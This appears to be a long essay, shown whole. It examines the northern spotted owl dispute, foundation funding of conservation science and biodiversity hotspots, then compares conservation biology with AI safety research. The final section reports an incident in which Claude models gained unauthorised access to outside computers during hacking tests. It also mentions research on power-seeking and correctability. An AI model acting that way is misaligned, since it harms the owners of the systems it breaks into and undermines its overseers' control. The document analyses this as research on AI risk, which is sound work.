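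On the day of the exemptions, Interior Secretary Manuel Lujan also proposed protecting about half the land that the government's own recovery team recommended, to save about half the jobs at risk. He acknowledged that this would give the owl a 50 per cent chance of extinction within a century. The plan had no legal basis, but Lujan stated the trade-off more openly than most of those who argued in court.

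In 1991 the biologists David Anderson and Kenneth Burnham combined the available studies and found that owls were disappearing faster than previously thought. Dwyer ordered the Forest Service to take this finding into account. Two years later a team of federal scientists, several of whom later advised President Clinton, concluded that the analysis, and especially what some University of Washington scientists had inferred from it, had probably overstated the decline. So biologists who favoured protection were willing to correct an error that helped their side.

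### The Northwest Forest Plan

Clinton held a conference on the dispute in Portland in April 1993 and appointed a scientific team, again under Thomas, to prepare options. The resulting Northwest Forest Plan of 1994 covered 24 million acres of federal land and aimed to protect more than 1,000 old-forest species, including the owl. It reduced planned federal timber harvests by 75 per cent. Thomas, whom Clinton made chief of the Forest Service, later complained that the actual reduction was larger than his team had intended.

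The team worked less openly than Thomas's first committee. A federal judge in Washington, DC, found that it had broken ten provisions of the law on advisory committees, including requirements for balanced membership and open meetings. Dwyer still upheld the plan in 1994, ruling that a later public comment period had corrected the defects.

Many of the people involved had always treated the owl as a stand-in for old-growth forest. Stahl told a conference in 1988 that it was "a perfect species to use as a surrogate", since it needed a lot of old growth and was close to extinction, but not too close. Thomas also called it a surrogate. The law encouraged this, because it protected species but gave no comparable protection to ancient forests. Still, it came close to what Pielke calls stealth advocacy. People who wanted to save forests for their beauty or their other wildlife had to argue about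 the owl's population growth rate (λ), and loggers could reasonably feel that the real dispute was about something else.

### The disputed jobs

Estimates of the jobs at risk ranged from under 10,000 to an industry figure of 140,000, but most fell between 20,000 and 40,000. Forty-eight mills in Oregon, Washington and Idaho closed between January 1989 and the time Flournoy wrote, and about 5,500 people lost their jobs.

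Defenders of the owl replied that machines had already eliminated more jobs than protecting the owl would. According to one report, timber output rose by 16 per cent in the 1980s while employment in Oregon's logging industry fell by 16 per cent, so output per worker rose by about 38 per cent. Companies were also exporting raw logs that local mills could have sawn, and by some estimates the old growth in western Washington and Oregon would have run out within 30 years anyway.

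These facts make it wrong to blame every closed mill on the owl. But while automation had been reducing employment gradually, cutting federal harvests by three-quarters within a few years was bound to eliminate jobs that would otherwise have lasted longer. Flournoy, who supported the protections, wanted Congress to help the communities hurt by the cuts.

### What happened to the owls

In *Range-wide declines of northern spotted owl populations in the Pacific Northwest* (2021), Alan Franklin and colleagues analysed decades of records from 11 study areas. Owl numbers were falling by 6 to 9 per cent a year in six areas and by 2 to 5 per cent in the other five. Seven areas lost at least 65 per cent of their 1995 population in about 25 years, whereas Thomas's committee had expected a loss of 40 to 50 per cent over a century.

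The main cause was the barred owl, which had hardly figured in the legal battle. This larger and more aggressive relative of the spotted owl had spread west from eastern North America during the twentieth century and was driving spotted owls from their territories. A Bureau of Land Management report from the 1980s mentioned barred owls displacing spotted owls in some places, but concluded that habitat loss was the main problem. That conclusion was reasonable given how few barred owls there were at the time, but relying on it proved harmful because habitat reserves could not keep barred owls out.

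David Wiens of the US Geological Survey and colleagues tested the explanation experimentally in *Invader removal triggers competitive release in a threatened avian predator* (2021). In five study areas, they shot barred owls in some parts and left them alone in others. Spotted owls then declined by 0.2 per cent a year where the team had removed barred owls and by 12.1 per cent a year where it had not. Over ten years, those rates would leave 98 per cent of the spotted owls with removal and 28 per cent without it.

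This is much stronger evidence than either side brought to court in 1989, because the comparison areas show what would have happened without the removals. The Northwest Forest Plan has no such comparison. Franklin's team found that barred owls did less damage where there was more suitable habitat, but not enough less to reverse the decline. So the biologists were right that the owls needed old forest, and very probably right that more logging would have hastened their loss. They were also right to advise action before they could measure λ precisely. But they were wrong to expect that enough well-placed forest would eventually stabilise the population.

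Boyce was right that modellers had presented some assumptions about fragmentation as findings. But the lack of reliable evidence for a decline in 1989 did not mean that the owls were safe, and if the government had waited for better data, there would have been much less old forest left to protect.

### The cull and the forest plan since 2024

In August 2024 the Fish and Wildlife Service adopted its 30-year plan for trained shooters to cull barred owls. Animal-welfare groups, whose cause Soulé had kept separate from conservation, sued. The experiment shows that removal works while it continues, but barred owls from surrounding forests can move back in, so the killing may have to continue indefinitely. In October 2025 the US Senate voted 72 to 25 against a resolution to cancel the plan. The plan permits removals but does not require anyone to carry out or fund them.

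The rules for the forest are also under revision. In November 2024, the U.S. Forest Service announced a draft amendment to the Northwest Forest Plan and listed wildfire, climate change and the inclusion of tribes among its main concerns. The agency's *Northwest Forest Plan Amendment* page gave March 2026 as the estimated date for a decision, but the agency started again under the Trump administration, after receiving more than 3,400 comments on the draft. Missoula Current reports that environmental groups fear the new version will allow more logging in mature and old forests. According to FEA's *US Forest Service to Revise Northwest Forest Plan*, the agency intended to publish the new version in autumn 2026 and then take comments for 90 days. On that timetable, any final change would come in 2027 at the earliest.

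The viability rule that Dwyer enforced is also gone. Its replacement, published in the Federal Register (2012), requires forest plans to use the best available scientific information and provide ecological conditions that support a diversity of plants and animals. Some states have meanwhile set their own policies. April Ehrlich (2026), in *Oregon forges ahead with endangered species protections, despite federal changes*, reported in July that Oregon's forest regulators had approved a 70-year plan to protect state forests, even though the Trump administration had changed the Endangered Species Act.

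## Conservation organisations and foundations as funders of research

Both sides in the spotted owl dispute recruited scientists, but most research in conservation biology has no opposing sponsor. The money comes mainly from government agencies, universities, charitable foundations and conservation organisations. The last two exist partly or wholly to save species, and their money could affect which questions scientists ask or which answers they report. There is good evidence that it affects the questions, but only scattered anecdotes suggest that it affects the answers.

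### What foundations want from science

Private foundations were supporting leading conservation biologists by the early 1990s. The W. Alton Jones Foundation in Virginia expected to give about $7 million for environmental protection in 1991, and its grantees included Paul Ehrlich and Thomas Lovejoy. Spector's *Foundation Funds Environmental Research With Policy Focus* quotes the foundation's goal as "not to further science per se, but to use science to help solve" current problems. The Pew Charitable Trusts began a conservation scholars' programme at about the same time and later limited it to marine work.

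In *Enhancing the Engagement of U.S. Private Foundations with Conservation Science*, Zavaleta, Miller and colleagues (2008), most of whom worked for foundations, surveyed the Consultative Group on Biological Diversity, a forum of American grant-makers. Of its 51 members, 38 replied. These donors gave $340 million for conservation in 2005, including $62 million for science. They mostly preferred research that would soon help protect a place or a species, and many thought public agencies should pay for the rest. One respondent considered foundation money "better spent on influencing the research agenda of publicly funded institutions", because it went further that way.

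That is an open statement of intent, though from one person. Donors wanted much more research on people, on threats to ecosystems and on whether conservation projects work. These wishes were not especially self-serving, since research on whether projects work can embarrass the organisations that run them. Less encouragingly, donors got their scientific information mainly from their own grantees. A foundation therefore learns which science matters partly from scientists it already funds, and hears less from others who might disagree.

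### Fellowships and staff scientists

Fellowships influence the field more slowly, by helping to decide who enters it. The Doris Duke Charitable Foundation started its conservation fellowships at three universities in 1997, then shared $2.61 million among Cornell, Duke, Michigan, Montana, Wisconsin and Yale. The individual grants ranged from $245,000 to $625,000, according to the foundation's *Promoting Conservation Leadership*. Each master's student could receive up to $32,000 towards tuition, an internship at a non-profit conservation organisation and the repayment of student loans, according to Sinclair (2000) in *Environmental institute awarded $245,000 for fellowships*. The foundation let the universities choose the fellows, but it selected universities committed to training practitioners and set terms that steered students towards conservation work.

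David H. Smith, the founder of the Cedar Tree Foundation, set up the Smith fellowships for postdoctoral researchers in 1998 with a grant to The Nature Conservancy. The Conservancy supported 34 fellows over six years and gave them mentors from its staff. In 2005 the programme moved from the Conservancy, which buys land, to the Society for Conservation Biology, a scientific society with the same mission. Fellows testified to Congress in the first full year under the society.

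Conservation organisations also employ scientists, and 24 per cent of respondents to a 2009 survey of the society's North American members worked for one. In *Conservationists: don't forget the academics*, John Bates complained that the organisations' science was largely limited to gathering enough information to argue for protecting a region, and to monitoring large animals. This is one scientist's impression, and Peter Kareiva was able to attack the field's favourite ideas in public while on the staff of The Nature Conservancy. Still, people in the field worried about what donors would think. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the 2014 appeal for a truce over the new conservation included the complaint that the quarrel was "inhibiting funding". A junior employee might reasonably conclude that it was better to keep some disagreements private.

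### Who pays for which studies

The best measurements come from Bakker, Baum and colleagues (2010), in *The changing landscape of conservation science funding in the United States*. They read the acknowledgements in 482 research papers published between 1987 and 2009, nearly all in *Conservation Biology*, and counted 1,540 mentions of funders. The American federal government received 37 per cent of the mentions. Conservation and other non-governmental organisations received 16 per cent, and foundations 11 per cent. But funders had different favourites:

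| Subject | Funder | Share of mentions for this subject | Share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | Non-governmental organisations | 25% | 16% |
| Tropical regions | Non-governmental organisations and foundations | 37% | 28% |
| Social and economic questions | Non-governmental organisations and foundations | 43% | 28% |
| Birds | Federal agencies other than the National Science Foundation | 31% | 22% |
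| Fish | Federal agencies other than the National Science Foundation | 28% | 22% |

Bakker and colleagues suggested that organisations favour mammals because their donors do, and that agencies favour birds and fish because of their economic and recreational value. Twenty-two per cent of the papers were about mammals and only 11 per cent were about invertebrates, although nearly all known animal species are invertebrates.

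The organisations' money explains little of this imbalance. If they had funded nothing and nobody had replaced them, research on mammals would have kept 75 per cent of its support, and the field as a whole 84 per cent. If papers fell in proportion, the share about mammals would drop only from 22 per cent to about 20 per cent (22 × 0.75/0.84). Most of the preference for mammals must come from other funders or from biologists themselves.

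The balance between funders also shifted. The odds that a mention was of a foundation rose by 4.5 per cent a year, or by a factor of about 2.6 over the whole period (1.045²²). For federal agencies other than the National Science Foundation, the odds fell by 2 per cent a year, or by about a third in all. These figures count mentions rather than money, so a grant of $5,000 counted as much as one of $5 million. But rough spending figures also suggest a shift towards foundations. Federal spending on related research was almost flat between 1981 and 2003, while foundations' giving grew quickly.

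Bakker and colleagues also surveyed 285 American members of the society, and 64 per cent said that changes in their funding sources had moderately or substantially affected the type of research they did. Scientists may misjudge their own motives, but they have little reason to exaggerate how much funding affects their choice of research. The survey is therefore direct evidence that funders influence what biologists study, though it did not examine whether they influence the results. All eight researchers were Smith fellows, so they had a personal interest in the subject.

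### Twenty-five hotspots

Scientists have drawn maps to help foundations decide where to spend money on saving species. The most influential began with Norman Myers, whose figure of 40,000 extinctions a year had caused trouble. In 1988 he argued that conservationists were spreading their efforts too thinly, and named ten tropical forests as *hotspots*, places that had many species found nowhere else and were losing habitat fast. He added eight more hotspots in 1990.

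*Biodiversity hotspots for conservation priorities* (Myers, Mittermeier and colleagues, 2000) made the definition of a hotspot exact. A region had to have at least 1,500 endemic plant species, or 0.5 per cent of the world's total, and to have lost at least 70 per cent of its original vegetation. Twenty-five regions qualified. Their remaining natural vegetation covered only 1.4 per cent of the Earth's land, but it was the only home of 44 per cent of plant species and 35 per cent of mammal, bird, reptile and amphibian species.

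The thresholds were reasonable but had odd effects. The tropical forests of Queensland failed to qualify as a hotspot, although they have about 1,200 endemic plant species in less than 11,000 square kilometres, or roughly 11 per 100 square kilometres. Brazil's Cerrado, a vast savanna, qualified with 1.2 per 100 square kilometres because it has 4,400 in total. Raising the threshold for lost vegetation from 70 to 90 per cent would have left only 11 hotspots.

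Three of the five authors worked for Conservation International, whose programme centred on hotspots. Myers and colleagues wrote that the strategy had attracted about $400 million since 1989, and asked for $20 million per hotspot per year, or $500 million a year. They also thanked CEMEX, a Mexican cement company, for "major financial support". Conservation International was thus publishing the scientific case for its own fundraising plan in *Nature*, partly with a company's money. This is a plain conflict of interest, but nobody has shown that it altered the figures. The World Wildlife Fund (WWF), which competed for the same donors, provides a partial check. It had its own map of *ecoregions*, areas with distinct sets of species and environmental conditions, and Myers and colleagues reported that the hotspots overlapped by 92 per cent with the most endangered ecoregions on WWF's list.

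Once biodiversity hotspots had been mapped, foundations funded work in them. The MacArthur Foundation spent $15 million a year on hotspots from 1990, according to Scientific American's *Is Focusing on "Hot Spots" the Key to Preserving Biodiversity?* (2008). Conservation International grew from fewer than 100 employees in 1990 to about 900. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation gave it $261.2 million for work in hotspots and tropical wilderness, including $40 million for field stations. Myers told the magazine that the effect of the hotspot idea he was proudest of was "the mobilizing of $850 million."

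Some of that money would have gone to rainforests anyway, and no study has estimated how much. But donors said they were funding hotspots, and Conservation International organised its work around them, so hotspots are the clearest case of a scientific idea and its funders together determining the field's priorities.

### The case for coldspots

In *Conserving Biodiversity Coldspots*, Kareiva and Marvier (2003) objected that focusing on hotspots makes sense only if the sole aim is to protect the most species in the smallest area. They compared Ecuador, which has about 21,800 species of plants and vertebrates, with Montana, which has about an eighth as many. Protecting 18,000 species in Ecuador and 2,000 in Montana saves the same total as protecting 19,000 and 1,000. But the first plan protects 82 per cent of Ecuador's species instead of 87, a difference that even good monitoring might miss,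 and 74 per cent of Montana's instead of 37, which anyone would notice.

They also noted that a salt marsh may have only 20 or 30 plant species, none of them endemic, yet one estimate valued its services to people at nearly $10,000 per hectare a year, about five times the figure for tropical forest. Kenya was a high priority when they ranked countries by their number of threatened mammal and bird genera. They wrote that it had never been identified as a hotspot. That was not quite right, because one of the 25 hotspots extends into Kenya's coastal forests, but the Kenyan antelopes that concerned them live mostly outside those forests.

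These are good arguments against using one map for everything, but weaker ones against using it to save as many species as possible, which was Myers's stated aim. Mike Hoffmann of Conservation International told *Scientific American* that three-quarters of threatened land vertebrates lived only in hotspots. Kareiva, by then chief scientist of The Nature Conservancy, another competitor for donations, told the magazine that the concept had no scientific basis "at all", but also credited it with making conservation more analytical.

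Other criticisms concerned the data. Walter Jetz and Tien Ming Lee found that the regions people had damaged most in the past often differed from those facing the most damage in future. Central Africa did not qualify as a hotspot because most of its forest was still standing, although governments had granted logging concessions to more than 30 per cent of it. A letter to *American Scientist* added that the ranking of hotspots changes as biologists discover species, and that they discover more where they spend more time. If donors pay for surveys mainly in hotspots, those places will seem increasingly rich in species compared with the rest.

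Kareiva and Marvier thought ecoregions were useful for measuring biological value but poor guides to what a project could achieve, since organisations have to work with governments, whose borders don't match those of ecoregions. They blamed the popularity of hotspots on officials "seduced by the simplicity" of the idea, and suggested that this might be why a tenth of the World Bank's biodiversity projects were in Brazil. This was a guess, and Brazil would rank high on many lists of conservation priorities because it is huge and may have more plant species than any other country.

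### Mac Chapin's charge

The anthropologist Mac Chapin, who had worked with indigenous peoples for more than 35 years, complained in *A Challenge to Conservationists* (Chapin 2004) that maps based on plant counts leave out the people who live among the plants. He accused WWF, Conservation International and The Nature Conservancy of neglecting indigenous peoples, and sometimes abusing them, as the organisations grew rich on corporate and government money.

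In 1989 a federation of indigenous organisations from the Amazon proposed an alliance with environmentalists. Chapin wrote that the joint projects that followed mostly failed because conservationists designed and ran them. The conservation organisations then turned to large-scale plans based on biology, which appealed to donors and gave residents little say. A director at WWF told him, "We don't work with indigenous people." A biologist at Conservation International who worked with the Kayapó of Brazil said, "Quite frankly, I don't care what the Indians want."

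As part of his evidence, Chapin reported that USAID, the American government's aid agency, had given roughly $270 million for conservation between 1990 and 2001, and that WWF had received about 45 per cent of the money available. The Nature Conservancy had about 1,900 corporate sponsors, which gave $225 million in 2002. Chapin argued that organisations with such backers would not oppose oil companies or governments. In 2003, while Oxfam America was helping an indigenous group fight ChevronTexaco, the conservation organisations were accepting the company's money.

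This shows a conflict of interest and a pattern of silence, but the organisations might have stayed silent anyway. They said they were apolitical and that governments should settle such disputes. Chapin had firmer evidence about a fund that Conservation International ran with the World Bank and others. The fund's guidelines limited Conservation International's own share of the grant money to half, but it received 78 per cent in the first two years of the fund's Latin American programme.

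Chapin also said the organisations divided the world into territories. Conservation International had Suriname and Guyana, for example, and the most powerful groups sometimes pressed foundations to keep rivals out. This could affect science, because a researcher in a remote forest may depend on whoever runs the field station. But his examples concerned competing organisations, and a biologist denied access over unwelcome results would be much stronger evidence of an effect on science.

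Chapin's most serious allegation about research involved the Ford Foundation, which had commissioned two studies of the complaints. According to him, two members of Ford's board, who were also the presidents of WWF and the International Union for Conservation of Nature, recommended keeping the studies from the public, and Ford never published them. It then paid those two organisations to investigate further. The studies were quick sketches that Ford had not originally meant to publish, so withholding them was not quite the same as suppressing a finished paper. But the two board members led organisations with a stake in the subject, one of which was a target of the complaints.

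### The replies

Flavin wrote in *A challenge to conservationists: Phase II* that the article brought *World Watch*, which published it, more letters than at any time since the magazine began in 1988. Farias replied in *From the Ford Foundation* that the article contained factual errors and gave a misleading picture of donors' work. Seligmann, in *From Conservation International*, called it "fraught with errors and unsubstantiated assertions". He noted that Conservation International had adopted a policy on indigenous peoples in 1996 and had helped the Kayapó since 1992 to protect their 28 million acres and earn a living without uncontrolled logging. Both sides used the Kayapó as evidence, and both could be right, because an organisation can do useful work in a place where one of its biologists is contemptuous of the residents.

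WWF conceded the most. In *From the World Wildlife Fund (WWF)*, Roberts objected to exaggerations but promised that WWF would re-evaluate its policy, examine its large programmes and listen more closely to indigenous peoples. In World Watch's *More responses to "A Challenge to Conservationists"*, a programme director at The Nature Conservancy, also an anthropologist, agreed that indigenous lands should be more central to the organisations' work. But the director defended competition for funds and the division of territory, arguing that competition improved proposals and dividing territory avoided duplication. The director also argued that maps based on biology led conservationists towards indigenous peoples, who held title to more than 20 per cent of the Amazon basin.

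This fairly answers the claim that biology excludes people, but choosing a place for its species does not oblige anyone to consult its residents. Jack Vanderryn of the Moriah Fund, one of the foundations that had raised the issue, wanted communities to be equal partners in planning from the start. GRAIN reports that at a world conservation congress in Bangkok that November, the Maasai leader Martin Saning'o told delegates, "We are enemies of conservation."

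Chapin had admitted that nobody knew whether the abuses were widespread or exceptional, since no one had evaluated them thoroughly and independently. In *The author's response*, he quoted an official at one of the large organisations who thought many colleagues agreed with him but "will not dare say a thing". In an interview with Sridhar, also titled *A challenge to conservationists* (2022), he recalled that the head of a small foundation had offered the magazine $30,000 to destroy the 30,000 printed copies and publish a milder version. She had told neither Chapin nor the editor, and the plan soon collapsed. The editor stood by Chapin, and the article appeared unchanged. If Chapin's account is accurate, a funder tried directly to control what people read about conservation.

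### Larger gifts and less government money

Hotspots are still in use, and Conservation International's *Biodiversity Hotspots* now lists 36 of them, on 2.5 per cent of the Earth's land. But the largest new donor, the Bezos Earth Fund, chose its own priority regions. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, committed $10 billion to the fund in 2020, to be spent on climate and nature by 2030. The next year the fund promised $1 billion for protecting land and sea, beginning with the tropical Andes, the tropical Pacific and the Congo Basin. The Andes have more endemic plants than any other hotspot, but the Congo Basin had never qualified as one. The $1 billion was nearly three times what all the donors in Zavaleta's survey gave to conservation in 2005, before adjusting for inflation.

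A donor of that size can shift priorities faster than any journal article, but it can also change its mind. Foundations also depend on investment income. In the recession of 2008–2009, American foundations lost an average of a quarter of their endowments, and Bakker and colleagues reported that nearly all of the 100 largest planned to make no new awards in 2009. Chapin worried instead about sudden wealth, predicting in 2022 that donors in a hurry would either give small indigenous organisations more money than they could manage or keep funding the large conservation groups.

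In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, the American foreign aid agency, ending a source of money on which some conservation organisations had come to rely. WWF had at first refused to let the agency pay for more than half of any project, but according to Chapin, USAID later provided 80 to 90 per cent of the budget for a series of WWF projects.

Cuts in federal research spending at home would probably hurt research on birds and fish more than research on mammals, judging by the acknowledgements that Bakker and colleagues counted. Foundations could make up some of the difference, but many donors in Zavaleta's survey had left basic research to the government, which they assumed would fund it.

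## Conservation biology as a model for AI safety

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is research aimed at preventing harm from AI, including catastrophic harm from systems more capable than today's. Some researchers test whether an AI model will help a user build a weapon. Others study the computations inside models, or look for ways that people could supervise a system that knows more than they do. Philosophers and policy specialists also take part. Like conservation biologists, people who work on AI safety share a goal rather than a method, and many of them think they must act before they have all the facts.

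Conservation biology is a good model for the arguments a mission-driven crisis discipline has about its values, its boundaries and its relations with older professions, but a poorer guide to evidence and law. Biologists could count extinct bird species and do fieldwork in national forests. The worst disaster that AI safety researchers fear has never happened, and private companies own the most advanced systems.

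### Other uses of "crisis discipline"

Few writers have compared the two fields. The clearest borrowing of Soulé's term came from scholars of collective behaviour. In *Stewardship of global collective behavior* (2021), Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues argued that companies had rebuilt human communication to keep people online rather than to inform them, and called for a response like those in conservation and climate science. Two critics, Cheong and Jones, wanted immediate action to make online networks smaller. In *Reply to Cheong and Jones* (2021), Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom agreed about the urgency and cited Soulé on acting without complete understanding. But they warned that a hasty restructuring could cause new failures, and wrote that academics should not "engage in large-scale social engineering". They wanted scientists to raise the alarm and inform decisions, which is closer to Lackey's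 view of the role than to Soulé's.

Tegan Maharaj, a machine-learning researcher trained in ecology, compared the two subjects in a talk, *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*. In 2016 ecologists were already dealing with disasters, whereas Maharaj might still have said then that every AI disaster could be avoided. A more common comparison is with climate change. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren notes that both debates centre on a point of no return. None of these writers compared AI safety's institutions, funders, laws and record of prediction with those of conservation biology, so the parallels that follow on those subjects are interpretations, not findings from the literature.

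Conservationists also disagree about whether the "crisis discipline" label has helped them. *Beyond crisis and grief* argues that constant emphasis on emergency favours short-term fixes, encourages competition and can leave people resigned. AI safety researchers who expect a crisis within a few years have even more reason to neglect slow work.

### Three definitions of AI safety

AI safety researchers have not agreed on what their mission covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compare three definitions. Under the "Safety Conception", any research project belongs if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The "Catastrophic Conception" limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophes that future systems might cause. The "Engineering Conception" treats it as a branch of safety engineering, which has its own methods for identifying hazards and estimating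 how likely they are. The choice decides which projects count:

| Project | Safety | Catastrophic | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing racial bias in software that assesses loans | Yes | No | Only if it uses engineering methods |
| Asking whether highly capable agents would seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detecting inputs that a model was not built to handle | Yes | Only if the aim is to prevent catastrophe | Yes |

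Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the Safety Conception. They argue that it explains what the field's existing projects have in common, and that adopting it would reduce more harm, because officials would hear from experts on every kind of danger. But they think people in the field often act as though the Catastrophic Conception were true. They quote Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who describe practitioners as generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events".

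Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also want a broad definition. They warn that a focus on human extinction could exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt the danger of extinction resist safety measures in general. Surveys could test these predictions about how people will react, as they have tested whether scientists lose credibility through advocacy.

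To see what safety researchers study, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work in November 2023 and followed citation links from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 papers they found and sorted them into eight groups. The largest group dealt with "noise and outliers", such as wrongly labelled training examples. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included work on whether an AI agent would let people correct it. Tech Policy Press published an account of a similar survey, in which only a very small fraction of papers dealt explicitly with extinction and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical remedies.

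The search terms explain part of this result. They included every word beginning with "robust", which engineers commonly use for software that copes with bad data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the databases also leave out most preprints and the web forums where researchers discuss catastrophic risk. Their review is good evidence that a large technical literature on safety exists apart from any worry about extinction, but weak evidence about what people who call themselves AI safety researchers mostly do.

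The dispute resembles the one over the new conservation. Kareiva and Marvier wanted conservation, whose mission centred on other species, to include human welfare. Critics of the Catastrophic Conception similarly want AI safety to address present harms as well as future ones. Some would also change the field's methods. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the framing of the International AI Safety Report, a review prepared for a summit of governments, and recommends the older discipline of system safety instead. In both conservation and AI safety, the field's boundary affects who receives grants and whom officials invite to give advice.

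### Is there a shared postulate?

AI safety's nearest equivalent to Soulé's normative postulates is the claim that harm from AI is bad. Hardly anyone rejects this claim, so AI safety has an easier start than conservation biology had. Soulé's postulate of intrinsic value needed philosophers to defend it, and he eventually gave it up.

But agreeing on a value does little to settle which projects to fund. Suppose a donor can pay for one of two projects. One would certainly stop faulty software from wrongly cutting off 1,000 people's welfare benefits. The other would lower the chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people by one in a million, which saves 100 lives on average. To choose, the donor has to decide how many lost benefits are as bad as a death, and has to trust the figure of one in a million, which nobody can measure. If the true reduction is one in a billion, the second project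 saves a tenth of a life on average. Without such numbers, the donor cannot follow Harding and Kirk-Giannini's advice to judge every project on its merits.

Some people in the field also hold a more demanding value. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh connect the focus on extinction with *effective altruism*, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, and with *longtermism*, which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future. If the donor counts everyone who would never be born if humans went extinct, the second project can look far better even at one in a billion. Longtermism, which outsiders may not share, therefore affects priorities in AI safety much as intrinsic value does in conservation.

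Norton's convergence hypothesis suggests a way around the disagreement, because people who worry about today's users and people who worry about extinction may support much of the same research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh offer some support for this, noting that protecting a model against deliberate attack is useful now and later. The hypothesis is weak in both fields where something is hard to defend by its usefulness. The pupfish was one example, and research on controlling a kind of system that nobody has built is another.

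The two fields also share an argument about the burden of proof. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) argues that developers should have to show their technology is safe, and that safety researchers should not have to show it is dangerous. SCB's code of ethics endorsed a similar principle for anything that might harm nature. *AI Risk Skepticism* also urges safety researchers to be "non-compromising" to widen the range of opinions people consider respectable. This is worse advice than Noss gave conservation biologists, because a researcher who has promised not to compromise will find it hard to give up a cherished assumption when the evidence contradicts it.

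### Forums before journals

Professors founded conservation biology and had a peer-reviewed journal within two years of agreeing to form a society. AI safety developed largely outside universities, which *AI Risk Skepticism* attributes to doubts among mainstream AI researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces much of the field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago and drew in many researchers with his essays and Harry Potter fan fiction. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

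In 2021 the field still had no independent conference, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), only workshops and panels at larger ones. Much of its discussion took place on LessWrong, a web forum, and on a more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the second, a researcher must win the trust of existing members, and a job in the field is not enough. The abstract of a talk by Ahmed, published by Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, lists four places where the community forms its ideas:

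- career advice and web forums
- forecasts of AI progress
- safety research
- prize competitions

Ahmed's group argued that this culture fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge. The same is true of a society that made the value of natural diversity its first principle, so this does not show that the claims are wrong, though it gives outsiders a reason to check them.

Other computer scientists have become more sympathetic. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68 per cent of the machine-learning researchers surveyed wanted the field to give safety more priority, compared with 47 per cent in a similar survey in 2016. Some of the rise may come from different definitions of safety, since the later survey used a broad one that included making systems more robust. A researcher could want more of that work and still have a low opinion of LessWrong. Student demand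 has grown too. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its acceptance rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's.

Researchers in natural language processing, an older branch of computer science that deals with human language, have made a complaint that wildlife managers would recognise. They told Transformer that newcomers who study the inner workings of models "reinvent" existing methods because they pay too little attention to academic conferences. Krueger once listed the reasons safety researchers gave him for not publishing at such conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write the papers, and were too busy.

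AI safety researchers have a better excuse than conservation biologists for skipping peer review, because their subject changes faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months in advanced AI is like three years elsewhere. A panther population changes less between a paper's submission and its publication. Peer review in machine learning also works badly, partly because overworked reviewers hand the job to chatbots.

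Still, conservation biology benefited from having the dispute over Vellend's plant plots in its slower journals, where any ecologist could follow it. Arguments on LessWrong are quick and detailed, but academics who distrust the forum are unlikely to read them. AI safety researchers could publish quickly, then pay hostile specialists to review the most important claims.

### Warning of something that has never happened

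Estimates of extinction rates vary widely, but they start from hundreds of recorded cases. Nobody can calculate the rate of AI catastrophes in this way, and the absence of any so far is less reassuring than it may seem. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* each year, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The chance of ten quiet years falls below 5 per cent, the usual statistical threshold, only if the annual risk *p* is more than about 26 per cent, so ten quiet years rule out only risks above that level. Even 50 quiet years would rule out only risks above about 6 per cent. The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same, but AI systems change so quickly that earlier years are weak evidence about the next one. The record also does not support a high estimate.

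Developers therefore tend to describe the risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's Claude models acting on their own "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what developers or users intend, from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Nobody can check later whether "low" was accurate, whereas Lovejoy's forecast of extinctions by 2000 was precise enough for Lomborg to show that it was badly wrong.

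One alternative is to count lesser failures, as Pimm's team did when it tracked species moving towards extinction on the Red List. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of these cases among about 141,000 test transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It later found the fourth, then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious.

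The rate depends on which transcripts belong in the calculation, as extinction rates depend on which species do:

- 3 cases in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000.
- 4 cases in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million.

The first rate is more useful, because a model with no internet connection could not have broken into anyone's computer. But neither rate can be used to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Ecologists have at least a rough idea of how a threatened species becomes extinct, but nobody knows how many such break-ins, if any, would precede a disaster. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, concludes that researchers do not yet understand or measure misalignment well enough for upcoming systems.

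Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to check, and most have been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected models to solve 32 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they had solved 94 per cent by September.

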